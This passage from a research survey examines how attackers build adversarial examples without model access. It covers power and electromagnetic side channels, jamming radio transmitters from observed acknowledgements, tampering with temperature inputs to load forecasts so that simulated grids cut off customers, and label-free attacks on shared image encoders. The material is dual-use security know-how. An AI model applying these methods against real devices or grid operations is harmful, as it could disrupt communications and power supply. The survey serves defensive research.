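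Coqueret and colleagues report that 100% of the resulting adversarial examples fooled the target, compared with 56.61% of those made on a surrogate model. The score-based method works on the target itself, so any adversarial example it produces has already fooled the target. The 100% is therefore not an attack success rate. The researchers say the method sometimes produced no adversarial example within 10,000 steps, but not how often. The surrogate needed only about 6,000 queries, and its examples had smaller changes on average, with a Euclidean length of 5.80 compared with 7.54.

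They also left a comparison with label-only attacks to future work. That comparison would matter for any device that shows its predicted label, since an attacker could run a label-only attack on it without a probe or an open copy. Recording emissions is easier to justify when a device shows no output, because the attacker can get the label from the recovered logits.

The experiment was easier than a real attack might be. The team added a signal to mark when the softmax began, although they argue that the softmax's pattern is easy to recognise without it. They also compiled the software without optimisation and used a chip with no protection against this kind of measurement.

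### Power use and the missing signs

Recovering exact scores takes a detailed recording, while a simpler power meter gives only the total power use. In *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, Merkel (2022) worked out what an attacker could learn from that total. The target was a memory crossbar, a grid of electronic devices that stores a network's weights and multiplies by them in the same place. Other researchers had already proposed monitoring the currents in such grids to detect attacks.

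Each input pixel sets the voltage on one line of the grid. Each weight is the difference between two conductances, which measure how easily current flows through a device. One handles positive weights and the other negative ones. The cheapest arrangement in terms of power is to leave one of the two near zero, in which case their sum is proportional to the size of the weight. An attacker can switch on one pixel at a time and measure the total current. For pixel j this gives

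$$G_j \propto \sum_i |w_{ij}|$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from pixel j to output i. The slope of the loss for the same pixel is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i c_i\, w_{ij}$$

where $c_i$ says how strongly the loss reacts to output i for the current image. Suppose a pixel has weights of 3 and −3 to two outputs. The attacker measures a total of 6 whatever the image. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 1, the two weights cancel and the pixel has no effect on the loss. If $c_2$ is −1, they reinforce each other and the slope is 6. Power use cannot distinguish these cases.

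Over many images the differences in $c_i$ average out, and pixels with large weights do tend to have steep slopes. Merkel compared the power measurements first with the average size of each pixel's slope over all images, and then with the slopes for one image at a time. These are the correlations on the test images:

| Images and type of output | Correlation with the average slopes | Average correlation for single images |
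|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| MNIST, softmax | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, linear | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 0.91 | 0.33 |

The values were the same on the training images, except that the 0.98 was 0.99. The second column of figures is the relevant one because an attacker has to change a particular image. For CIFAR-10, a correlation of about 0.3 means the power measurements account for only about a tenth of the variation in the size of the slopes.

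Even if the measurements correlated perfectly with the size of each slope, they would not reveal its direction, so the attacker would not know whether making a pixel lighter or darker raises the loss. An attack on a single pixel can still work without this information. Changing the pixel with the largest power reading lowered the network's accuracy more than changing a random pixel, whether Merkel increased the pixel's value, decreased it or chose the direction at random, though increases worked best.

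When the attack changed more pixels, its success tended to fall. Merkel attributes this to the (1/2)^N chance of guessing all N directions correctly, but an attack does not need every direction to be right. It is better to compare the total effect of random guesses with that of correct ones. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 for each of the N pixels and the attacker changes each pixel by one unit. Correct directions raise the loss by N, while the effects of random directions mostly cancel and typically move it by only about √N, up or down.

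| Pixels changed | Chance that every sign is right | Rise in loss with correct signs | Typical change with random signs | Random as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 784 | 1 in 10²³⁶ | 784 | 28 | 4% |

Choosing the steepest pixels makes each contribution larger, but the contributions still cancel. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, spreading the change over more pixels of equal slope doesn't increase the typical effect for an attacker who doesn't know the signs. With the correct signs, the effect would grow with the square root of the number of pixels changed.

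This calculation does not fully explain why Merkel's attack became less successful in absolute terms, because the typical change with random signs still grows with the number of pixels. The paper gives no figures for that test.

An attacker who can also see the outputs may be able to get the signs from a surrogate model. Merkel trained surrogates to match both the target's outputs and its power use. On MNIST, this made attacks up to about 20% more effective when the surrogate had learned from raw scores. On CIFAR-10, the largest improvement was about 6%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The benefit also shrank as the number of queries grew. If the network is linear and its outputs are exact, an attacker can solve for every weight with as many independent queries as there are input values, and the power readings then add nothing.

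An earlier experiment by Li and Merkel (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks using Switching Power Information*, shows that a surrogate closer to its target does not necessarily produce adversarial examples that transfer better. They simulated a digital chip whose power use depended on how many hidden units switched on between one input and the next. Adding this information to the surrogate's training brought its weights up to 30% closer to the target's, measured by mean squared error, but its adversarial examples transferred no better than before, and sometimes worse. Li and Merkel suspect that the training got stuck, since many different patterns of switching produce the same total.

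Both papers relied on simulated power. Merkel assumed an ideal single-layer crossbar, and Li and Merkel assumed that the attacker could separate the hidden layer's power from that of the rest of the chip. Real measurements would be messier. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) notes that simulations often leave out stray electrical effects, voltage drops and differences between individual chips. A designer could also deliberately spoil the crossbar measurement by raising both conductances of a pair by the same amount, which leaves the weight unchanged but alters the total current and uses more power.

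### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that an attacker can infer a model's label from measured power far more easily than the model's confidence. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) tested whether a given image was in a model's training data. To explain why their method worked, they trained classifiers to predict properties of the model's output from power traces alone, averaging five readings per image.

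For a network trained on small photographs, the classifiers identified the predicted label 62% of the time, compared with 11% for always naming the most common of the ten labels. They did much worse on confidence. The researchers divided the highest probability into eight ranges, each 0.1 wide, and the best classifier averaged 28% accuracy across them, compared with 12.5% for guessing. For the gap between the two highest probabilities, its accuracy was 21%, compared with 11% for guessing.

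An attacker following the loss would have to detect changes much smaller than 0.1. These results do not rule that out, because the classifiers compared different images, and two versions of the same image might be easier to tell apart. The most informative part of the trace was near the end, where the processor picks the highest score. Coqueret and colleagues recovered exact scores from a similar comparison, but they had about a hundred times as many training traces and recorded electromagnetic emissions at close range. The weak results for confidence may therefore be due more to the measurement than to a limit of the hardware.

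Sanjaya and Mishra still needed physical access to the target and a second device to train on. Other attacks measure power without a probe. Sanjaya and colleagues list attacks that do this through software, using monitoring tools that processors provide for other purposes, and attacks that use sensors elsewhere on the same hardware. The second approach suits FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that several cloud customers can share. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes earlier attacks that used such on-chip sensors to reconstruct the images a neural network was processing, and a recent one that did the same for audio. These attacks show that power readings can contain detailed information about the input, and that an attacker can collect them without touching the device. The reconstruction itself doesn't help someone making an adversarial example,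 because they already know the input.

Timing leaks also occur on accelerators, although the tests on the Jetson Nano and the Edge TPU found no advantage. *GATEBLEED* (2025) exploits power gating, which saves energy by switching an accelerator off while it is idle. Sanjaya and Mishra list it among the attacks that use the resulting delays to reveal training data. Parallel processing does not hide these delays, but a delay that separates training images from others does not necessarily track small changes in the loss.

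Total running time on the Jetson Nano was useless as a proxy, but the device also leaks information through its GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that used these emissions to recover the weights of a network's convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. It took about 15 million recordings over ten days, and the attacker had to know the network's architecture and choose its inputs. An attacker who recovers all of a model's weights no longer needs a proxy.

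## What can be learned from feedback meant for someone else?

An attacker who cannot query a model may still learn to predict its decisions by observing their effects. The timing and power attacks all depended on submitting an input and measuring how the hardware responded. An attacker cannot do this to a radio transmitter that decides when to send by classifying signals from its own antenna, without reporting the result. But when one of its messages arrives, the receiver broadcasts an acknowledgement that anyone in range can detect. Similarly, *Fun-tuning* (2025) shows that the training losses a commercial fine-tuning service reports to its customers can serve as a proxy for a language model's hidden loss.

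### Two classifiers on one radio channel

*Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018) simulates a transmitter that shares a channel with another source of traffic. At the start of each time slot, the transmitter measures the signal power on the channel, and a neural network uses the ten latest measurements to classify the channel as idle or busy. Recent slots help predict the next one because the other source tends to send in bursts. If the channel seems idle, the transmitter sends one packet. The receiver acknowledges the packet at the end of the slot if the signal was strong enough compared with noise and interference.

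An observer at a different location takes its own measurements and notes whether an acknowledgement follows. It does not need to decode the acknowledgement. Acknowledgements are short, come a fixed time after the data and are easy to pick up even when the signal is weak, so encrypting them would not hide them. The observer then trains a classifier of its own, which differs from the transmitter's in both inputs and labels:

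| | Transmitter's classifier | Observer's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The transmitter's ten latest power measurements | The observer's ten latest power measurements |
| Label | Channel idle or busy | Acknowledgement or none |
| Needed for a positive label | The other source is silent | The transmitter sends a packet and it arrives |

Even a perfect copy of the transmitter's network would be of limited use to the observer, who could not feed it the transmitter's measurements. Those measurements reflect a different path from the source and different noise than the observer's own. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, add that the observer cannot submit an input to the transmitter's network and read the label. Papernot and colleagues chose their queries to locate the target's decision boundary, but a radio observer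 has to learn from whatever traffic occurs.

The surrogate works anyway because both classifiers depend on whether the other source is transmitting. When that source is silent, both sets of measurements are low, the transmitter sends, and an acknowledgement usually follows. In a test of 500 slots without interference, the transmitter classified every slot correctly. It sent 400 packets, of which 383 arrived and 17 were lost to random channel conditions. The acknowledgements therefore matched the transmitter's decisions in 483 of the 500 slots, a correlation of about 0.90. The 17 mismatches don't hurt the observer, because it has no reason to interfere with packets that would be lost anyway.

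The transmitter is easier to predict because it is accurate. If it often misread the channel, many of its mistakes would come from noise at its own antenna, which the observer cannot measure.

### The result under attack

The observer sent an interfering signal whenever it expected an acknowledgement. This reduced the number of packets that got through from 383 to 25. The observer failed to predict 16 of the 383 successful transmissions (4%), so at least nine of the 25 packets must have got through despite interference. It also interfered needlessly in 17 of the other 117 slots (15%).

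Erpek and colleagues compared this observer with two simpler ones:

| When the observer interferes | Packets delivered in 500 slots |
|---|---|
| Never | 383 |
| In a random half of the slots | about 192 |
| When the power in the current slot is above a threshold | 70 |
| When the surrogate predicts an acknowledgement | 25 |

The threshold was enough to cause most of the damage without a neural network. However, the researchers chose the best threshold by comparing its predictions with the actual outcomes, which an observer who ignored acknowledgements could not have done.

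The simulated channel also seems to have been easy to predict. In a separate test, a classifier trained on only ten slots was right about 80% of the time. The simulation had one source, while a real channel may have many that come and go.

In these experiments the observer uses the surrogate's forecasts to interfere with the data and leaves the transmitter's input alone, so it makes no adversarial examples. Sagduyu and colleagues tested both this attack and one that does change the input. They measured throughput, the rate of successful delivery, as a share of what a perfect classifier would achieve. Interfering with the data reduced it from 96.43% to 22.70%. When the observer instead transmitted during the short period when the transmitter measures the channel, throughput fell to 8.04%, because the transmitter mistook 92% of idle slots for busy ones. This second attack is closer to an adversarial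 example, but the change to the input was not small, since the observer transmitted at the same power as the other source.

### Deliberate wrong decisions

The transmitter cannot stop the observer from detecting acknowledgements, but it can make them less informative. Erpek and colleagues tested a defence in which the transmitter gives the observer misleading training labels by sometimes staying silent on a channel it believes is idle or sending on one it believes is busy. It does this in the slots where its classifier is most confident, because the observer can predict those best.

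| Slots with a deliberate wrong decision | Successful transmissions the observer fails to predict | Other slots in which it expects an acknowledgement | Packets delivered in 500 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 15% | 25 |
| 10% | 18% | 24% | 66 |
| 20% | 33% | 33% | 108 |
| 30% | 34% | 38% | 97 |
| 40% | 36% | 37% | 89 |
| 50% | 39% | 38% | 85 |

The best result, at the 20% setting, is more than four times the undefended one but still far below 383. Part of the shortfall comes from the defence itself, which reduces normal throughput by about a fifth. An observer that interferes at random halves deliveries whatever the transmitter does. Against that observer, the transmitter delivered 153 packets at that setting, so it would have delivered about 306 without interference.

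This loss brings no benefit against observers that do not learn from acknowledgements. At the 20% setting, deliveries fell from 70 to 60 against the threshold observer and from about 192 to 153 against the random one. The transmitter may have no information about which kind of observer is present, so Erpek and colleagues had it try different settings and keep the one with the highest throughput. It chose 20% against the surrogate and zero against the other two.

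Sagduyu and colleagues describe the same defence as a leader-follower game, in which the transmitter commits to a rate of wrong decisions and the observer trains the best classifier it can in response. They tested it against an observer that imitates a high-priority user so that the transmitter backs off. The attack cut throughput to 11.92%, and the defence raised it to 32.31% when the transmitter made wrong decisions in 22% of the slots where it was confident. Some of that gain is probably luck, because wrong-decision rates of 21% and 23% raised throughput to only about 26%, which was also the average over all eleven rates they tried. Even 26% would be more than double the throughput without the defence.

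### Where the observer stands

An observer's location affects both how well it can predict the transmitter and how strongly it can interfere. To separate the two effects, Erpek and colleagues moved the observer first in a circle around the receiver, which changed only its distance from the other source, and then in a circle around that source, which changed only its distance from the receiver. Both circles had a radius of 10 units, which was also the transmitter's distance from the source.

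| Distance that varies | Successes not predicted, by distance from the source | Packets delivered, by distance from the source | Packets delivered, by distance from the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 1% | 19 | 16 |
| 10 | 4% | 25 | 25 |
| 15 | 6% | 27 | 104 |
| 20 | 14% | 57 | 218 |
| 24.1 | 22% | 91 | 279 |

The observer's predictions got worse with distance from the source, but weak interference limited the attack much more. At 24.1 units from the receiver, the observer predicted as well as it did at 10 units, yet 279 packets got through.

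The observer did best when it was closer to the source than the transmitter was. This suggests that receiving the source's signal clearly matters more than receiving it as the transmitter does. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same result in a simulation where the attacker did make adversarial examples. The attacker used a surrogate's gradient to design a signal that would make the transmitter mistake a busy channel for an idle one. When the attacker was moved away from the source but kept at a fixed distance from the transmitter, the highest success rate it could reach fell. An attacker half as far from the source as the transmitter also did better than one equally far, even though the second attacker's training data had the same distribution as the transmitter's.

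Changing the surrogate's architecture made almost no difference, so the main problem was the data available at the attacker's location. Most of these tests also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because they assumed that it knew the exact signal reaching the transmitter. When the attacker used its own received signal instead, it succeeded less often, and sending a stronger signal made the attack less effective. Kim and colleagues also ignored differences between the two sets of labels, which a real attacker would have to deal with.

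Collecting new data can make up for a change of location. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) measured how much data this takes for a different task, faking the radio reflections that a sensing system uses to monitor its surroundings. A surrogate trained from scratch needed 30,000 samples to predict the radio channel as accurately as the system's noise allowed. After the receiving antennas were moved slightly, a surrogate already trained on 135,720 samples needed fewer than 1,000 new ones. After a drastic rearrangement, it needed more, but fewer than a new surrogate.

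### Electricity load forecasts

Grid operators forecast the load, or total electricity demand, to decide which generators to run the next day. An attacker who wants the forecast to be wrong cannot know the actual demand, because it has not happened yet. But temperature correlates with demand, and operators usually get temperature forecasts from outside services, which may be easier to tamper with than the operators' own systems.

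Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, removed the need for a correct answer by having the attacker choose only a direction. Write f for the forecasting model, T for the temperatures it receives and T̃ for the altered ones. The attack is

$$\min_{\tilde T}\; \gamma f(\tilde T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde T - T\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

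where γ is 1 to lower the forecast and −1 to raise it. Without tampering, the models they tested were wrong by less than 2% on average, so pushing a forecast 10% in either direction will nearly always take it further from the truth.

Chen and colleagues tested two attack designs on hourly data for Switzerland from 2015 to 2017. In the first, the attacker never queries the target forecasting model, but trains a surrogate on recorded loads and temperatures and uses the surrogate's gradient. In the second, the attacker estimates the gradient by querying the target, which Chen and colleagues argue is possible when a company sells forecasting as a service.

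With changes of up to 4°F (2.2°C), the average percentage errors were as follows:

| Forecasting model | No attack | Surrogate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with longer memory | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

For other budgets, they report that in some hours the recurrent network's forecasts moved by more than 500 megawatts at 1°F and more than 1,200 megawatts at 5°F. The load was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts, so these are shifts of roughly 5% to 8% and 13% to 18%.

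The surrogate caused between 76% and 97% as much error as the queries did, but the attacker had the advantage of knowing what type of network the operator used and training on exactly the same data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that less data, or different data, could weaken the attack.

It is also unclear how much either design improves on common sense. Cold weather generally increases demand for heating, so an attacker could guess that lowering the temperatures would often raise the forecast. The researchers do not compare their designs with shifting every temperature by the same amount.

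Forecasts that are too low do more harm than forecasts that are too high, because they can leave the operator with too few generators ready, whereas high forecasts waste money on running unnecessary ones. In a ten-week simulation with temperature changes of up to 4°F, lowering the forecasts forced the operator to cut off some customers on 27% of days when the attack used the surrogate and 31% when it used queries. The simulated grid kept a reserve of only 3% of forecast demand, much less than the errors the attack caused, and had seven generators and no limits on its power lines.

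A companion paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added line limits and used a standard test network with 14 connection points. When the forecasts were clean, the operator never had to cut off customers. By changing temperature data by up to 5°F, an attacker who knew the network's layout could force cutoffs on more than 100 of 122 days. The query-based attack was about as effective as one with full access to the forecasting model.

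Both papers recommend checking the inputs for anomalies. Later researchers have tried training forecasting models on adversarial examples, which makes the models more robust but less accurate, according to a summary in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026). That summary also describes attacks on electricity price forecasts as largely unexplored.

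### Restoring power after an outage

Forecast errors may matter more after a blackout, when few generators are running and operators reconnect customers in stages. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates this on a standard test network divided into four microgrids, sections that each run on their own generators. The attacker doesn't know the true load, so it pushes the forecast away from a reference load based on either past demand or a surrogate's forecast.

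At each step, the attack changes only the few weather values to which the forecast is most sensitive. When it changed ten values per step, it increased the forecasting error on average 2.4 times as much as a standard gradient attack for one type of network and 3.4 times as much for another. Because the attack selects the values again at every step, it may change more than ten in total.

One microgrid recovered fully despite the attack. Two failed at the third stage of restoration, leaving 22% and 1% of their load without power. The fourth failed at the second stage, and 81% of its load stayed disconnected.

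The errors behind these failures were surprisingly small. In the worst-hit microgrid, the plan allowed for a load of 2,822 kilowatts at the second stage, and the actual load was 22 kilowatts (0.8%) higher. The plan had coped with an error of 21 kilowatts at the first stage, even though that was more than 3% of the much smaller load at that point. It couldn't cope at the second stage because, from then on, the simulation limited how quickly the generators could increase their output.

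A plan with so little room for error could fail even without an attacker. Chao and colleagues assumed that forecasts would be accurate if nobody tampered with them, but the Swiss models had ordinary errors of 1.5% to 1.7%, about twice the difference that stopped this restoration. They suggest having generators with fixed output carry more of the load in the early stages, so that the generators that adjust to balance supply and demand keep more capacity in reserve for later. This would help whether or not someone had tampered with the forecasts.

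## What replaces the true label?

An attack on a load forecast doesn't need the correct answer, because a large push in either direction makes the forecast worse. A classifier's labels have no such order, so the attacker needs another way to tell which changes lead to a wrong answer. In an untargeted attack, the attacker uses the true label only to know which answer to move away from, and the model's own prediction usually works just as well. Attackers can also use a related class or an objective that contains no labels.

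### What the label contributes

Write $z_j$ for the logit of label j and $p_j$ for its probability. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each term moves the input towards one wrong label and away from y, more strongly for likelier labels. The true label appears only as the index y, so a model with ten labels has only ten possible loss gradients at a given image. An attacker who picks the right label, even by guessing, has the exact gradient.

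### The predicted label

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommends replacing the true label with the label the model predicts. When the model classifies an input correctly, the two labels are the same, so the substitution makes no difference.

If the model's prediction is already wrong, the attack can correct it. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a wrong label, 0.3 to the true one and 0.1 to a third. The attack moves the image away from the wrong label, and three quarters of the pull is towards the true one. An attacker who checks only whether the answer changed would count a correction as a success. Leaving the image alone would be better, but the attacker doesn't know which images the model gets wrong.

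An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on a surrogate's prediction. This adds a second risk, because the surrogate may be wrong about an image that the target gets right.

An attacker can avoid moving towards the true label by aiming for the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which is almost never the true one. Kurakin and colleagues tested this on an ordinary ImageNet classifier whose parameters they had. With changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, many small steps towards the least likely label reduced the model's accuracy to 0.7%, compared with 25.9% for the same kind of attack moving away from the true label.

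They avoided the true label because of an effect they named label leaking. They had used a common defence, training a classifier on adversarial examples, which they made with the one-step sign attack. When they tested the classifier on more such examples, it was much more accurate on the altered images than on the originals. The one-step attack changes each image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the true label, and the classifier had learned to infer the label from the change.

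Accuracy can rise above its original level only if the classifier gets some images right that it previously got wrong. A change based on the classifier's own prediction can't help it do this, because the prediction depends only on the image and so adds no information about the true label. Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they made the examples without the true label. It also disappeared when they used many small steps, presumably because the results were less predictable.

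An earlier classifier of handwritten digits also leaked labels, but only 79 in a test set of 10,000, few enough for the effect to go unnoticed. Label leaking makes a defence look stronger than it is, so here using the substitute instead of the true label tests the defence more accurately.

### A related class

A predicted label is less useful when the surrogate and the target have different sets of labels. Most published tests avoid this problem by training both models on the same data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that such tests overstate how well attacks transfer. They trained each surrogate to recognise a single class, using pictures from the web. Attacks made on these surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy by only 11 to 21 percentage points on average.

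In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues link two models that share no classes by building a correspondence matrix. The attacker sends the target unaltered pictures from each of the surrogate's classes and counts the labels it returns. If the target labels most lizards as snakes, "lizard" can stand in for "snake". To make the target label an image "snake", the attacker changes the image so that the surrogate classifies it as "lizard". Building the matrix requires only the target's top label for each picture, and the attacker can reuse the matrix for other targets trained on the same classes.

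In their first test, the surrogates and the targets each had 15 classes, with no class in common. The surrogates were two networks attacked together, and the changes were at most 16 brightness levels. These are some of the results, averaged over six target models:

| Class the attacker wants | Class used on the surrogate | Any wrong answer | The wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 75.4% | 69.2% |
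| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Insect | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 45.9% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |

All six pairs had a strong link in the matrix, but the last two almost never produced the intended answer. The matrix measures correlations across inputs, such as the target's tendency to label whole pictures of boats as large vehicles. The attack depends on how the target responds when someone adds faint traces of a boat to a picture of something else, which the matrix doesn't measure.

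The starting image also mattered. The snake attack worked on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. The method mattered too. These results come from changing the surrogate's internal features to resemble those of the substitute class. Raising the surrogate's output for that class instead produced the wanted answer at most 14% of the time on average for any pair in this test.

In an untargeted attack, the substitute class doesn't have to resemble any of the target model's classes. *Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) studied models that a developer had adapted from a public ImageNet network by keeping its internal layers and training a new final layer. The paper's "label-blind" attacker knows which public network the developer used, but not the new labels or how many there are. The attacker runs the image through the original ImageNet classifier,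 picks one of the highest-ranked labels other than the top one, and changes the image to make that label more likely. The image need not belong to any ImageNet class, because the attack aims only to move the image's internal features towards those of something else.

The target model sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The attack raised the model's error rate from 22.10% to 66.19% with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so noise alone could account for about half of the increase. Aiming for more likely ImageNet labels worked better than aiming for unlikely ones.

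### Moving the features of a pretrained encoder

The ImageNet labels in the label-blind attack are only a means of moving the features, and an attacker can do that directly. Many applications now share a public encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, for a smaller model to interpret. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, make the features as unlike the original ones as possible:

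$$\min_{\delta}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here f is the encoder and μ is its average output over a set of images. The attacker subtracts μ because some encoders give every image similar features, which would make all the cosines high. The attacker needs to make a small random change to the image before starting the search, because the cosine is at its maximum at the original image and its slope there is zero.

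On DINOv2, a widely used encoder, the best version of this label-free attack lowered accuracy in classifying photographs from 96.3% to 0.1%. It also lowered the score for segmentation (outlining the objects in a picture) from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed for segmentation lowered that score to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. Across two sizes of encoder and several versions, the label-free attack was 80% to 102% as effective as an attack designed for the task. It also worked on a model that answers questions about pictures, although the attacker never used its language half.

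These attackers had the target's exact encoder, so their results show the effect of lacking the label and the task, but not of lacking the model. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 92.4% when the developer had retrained the whole DINOv2 encoder for the new task, but 10.4% when the developer had used LoRA, which trains small additions and leaves the original weights unchanged. Attacks also transferred poorly from one encoder to another.

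*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a similar attack that also disrupts attention, the mechanism these encoders use to combine information from different parts of an image. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) calls such attacks a significant risk to the practice of building on shared encoders.

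A targeted version replaces the target label with an image. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose a "threat image" and train a generator to alter other images so that the encoder gives them the same features. Any classifier built on that encoder should give them the same label as the threat image. The attacker doesn't choose that label directly. If the threat image shows a spider and the classifier has no spider class, the altered images get whatever label the classifier gives the spider.

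Averaged over ten encoders, the attack succeeded on 100% of images when both the generator and the classifier were trained on CIFAR-10. With the same generator, it succeeded on 93% of images from a similar collection and 61% from a collection of animal photographs. A generator trained on the animal photographs succeeded on at least 95% of images in all three collections. Retraining the encoder was a weaker defence here than in Pulfer and colleagues' tests, and the attack's average success rates were still between 84% and 100%. Lei and colleagues say their encoders changed very little during retraining, which may explain the difference.

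### Surrogates trained on a few dozen pictures

Some attackers have no suitable encoder, no access to the target and only a handful of pictures. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) tested this case with at most 20 pictures, including the one to be altered, from two classes. An ordinary classifier trained on so few pictures memorises them, and adversarial examples made on it hardly transfer.

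They trained autoencoders instead. An autoencoder compresses an image and then rebuilds it, so it can learn from every pixel, not just from one label per picture. Copying the input teaches it little about what the picture shows, so they used three harder tasks. The first is to turn a rotated picture upright. The second is to put a picture cut into four shuffled tiles back in order. The third is to turn every picture of a class into one particular picture of that class, the prototype. This third task uses labels, because the network has to tell the two classes apart.

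The attack changes the input so that the rebuilt picture moves away from the correct result and towards pictures of the other class. It then strengthens the resulting change in the network's middle layers, which improves transfer. Choosing pictures of the other class requires labels, so even the rotation and tile versions use them at this stage.

Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, removed the labels from both stages. Their method trains the autoencoder as follows:

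1. Rotate an unlabelled picture or shuffle its tiles.
2. Change the picture by up to 2 brightness levels, in the direction that makes the network's restoration worse.
3. Train the network to restore the original from both the changed and the unchanged version, and to give the two similar internal features.
4. Repeat with other pictures.

The second step makes it harder for the network to memorise its few examples. The attack changes an image to make the network's restoration as bad as possible.

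Both teams measured how accurate ImageNet classifiers remained on the same 5,000 altered images, with ε = 0.1. These are the averages for the seven target networks that both teams report:

| Surrogate | Where the method uses labels | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on 20 pictures | Training and attack | 80% |
| Autoencoder that copies its input | Attack | 56% |
| Shuffled tiles, Li and colleagues | Attack | 44% |
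| Rotation, Li and colleagues | Attack | 43% |
| Prototypes, Li and colleagues | Training and attack | 29% |
| Rotation, Malik and colleagues | Nowhere | 27% |
| Shuffled tiles, Malik and colleagues | Nowhere | 25% |
| Classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures | Training and attack | 34% |

Surrogates trained on 20 unlabelled pictures did better than a large classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled ones, but Li and colleagues attacked the large classifier without the extra stage that improves transfer, which gave the small surrogates an advantage. In a separate study on other test images, attacks made with a smaller classifier trained on the full labelled data reduced the targets' accuracy to between 10% and 14%.

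Malik and colleagues also allowed large changes to each pixel. Their ε of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, three times what Pulfer and colleagues allowed. When they reduced it to 0.08, accuracy under their tile method rose from 25% to 39%. Their advantage was also smaller against vision transformers, a newer type of network, where their label-free methods left accuracy at 41% to 43%, about the same as the 2020 prototype method.

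Training on more images made the attack on photographs stronger, even when those images were paintings. With ε = 0.08, the seven networks' accuracy on photographs was 30% under attack from a rotation surrogate trained on 79,000 paintings, compared with 40% for surrogates trained on 20 photographs each.

### What the substitutes cost

The studies above changed several things at once. Sun, Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the labels in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small classifier on 1,000 photographs and used only its first layer, since early layers detect simple patterns that a network can learn from little data. The attack changes an image so that its first-layer features match those of a second picture. During matching, it disturbs both sets of features in the way that most hinders the match, so that the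 result doesn't depend on the surrogate's errors.

The seven target models were 67% accurate on unaltered images. The attack reduced their accuracy to 17.4% when the surrogate had learned from labels, and to 18.1% when it had learned without labels by matching different versions of the same picture. Training without labels therefore weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. The shortage of data weakened it more, since the best attack from a surrogate with the full training set reduced accuracy to 9.7%.

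For untargeted attacks, then, a missing label is a minor problem compared with a poor surrogate. Targeted attacks lose much more, as a larger experiment by Inkawhich and colleagues shows. They used ImageNet surrogates to attack models that recognise 365 types of place. Eight of the 20 classes they aimed for also existed in ImageNet, and for the other 12 they used a related class, such as "mountain tent" for "campsite". Averaging their results for each group gives:

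| Class used on the surrogate | Any wrong answer | The wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same class | 89% | 44% |
| A related class | 84% | 26% |

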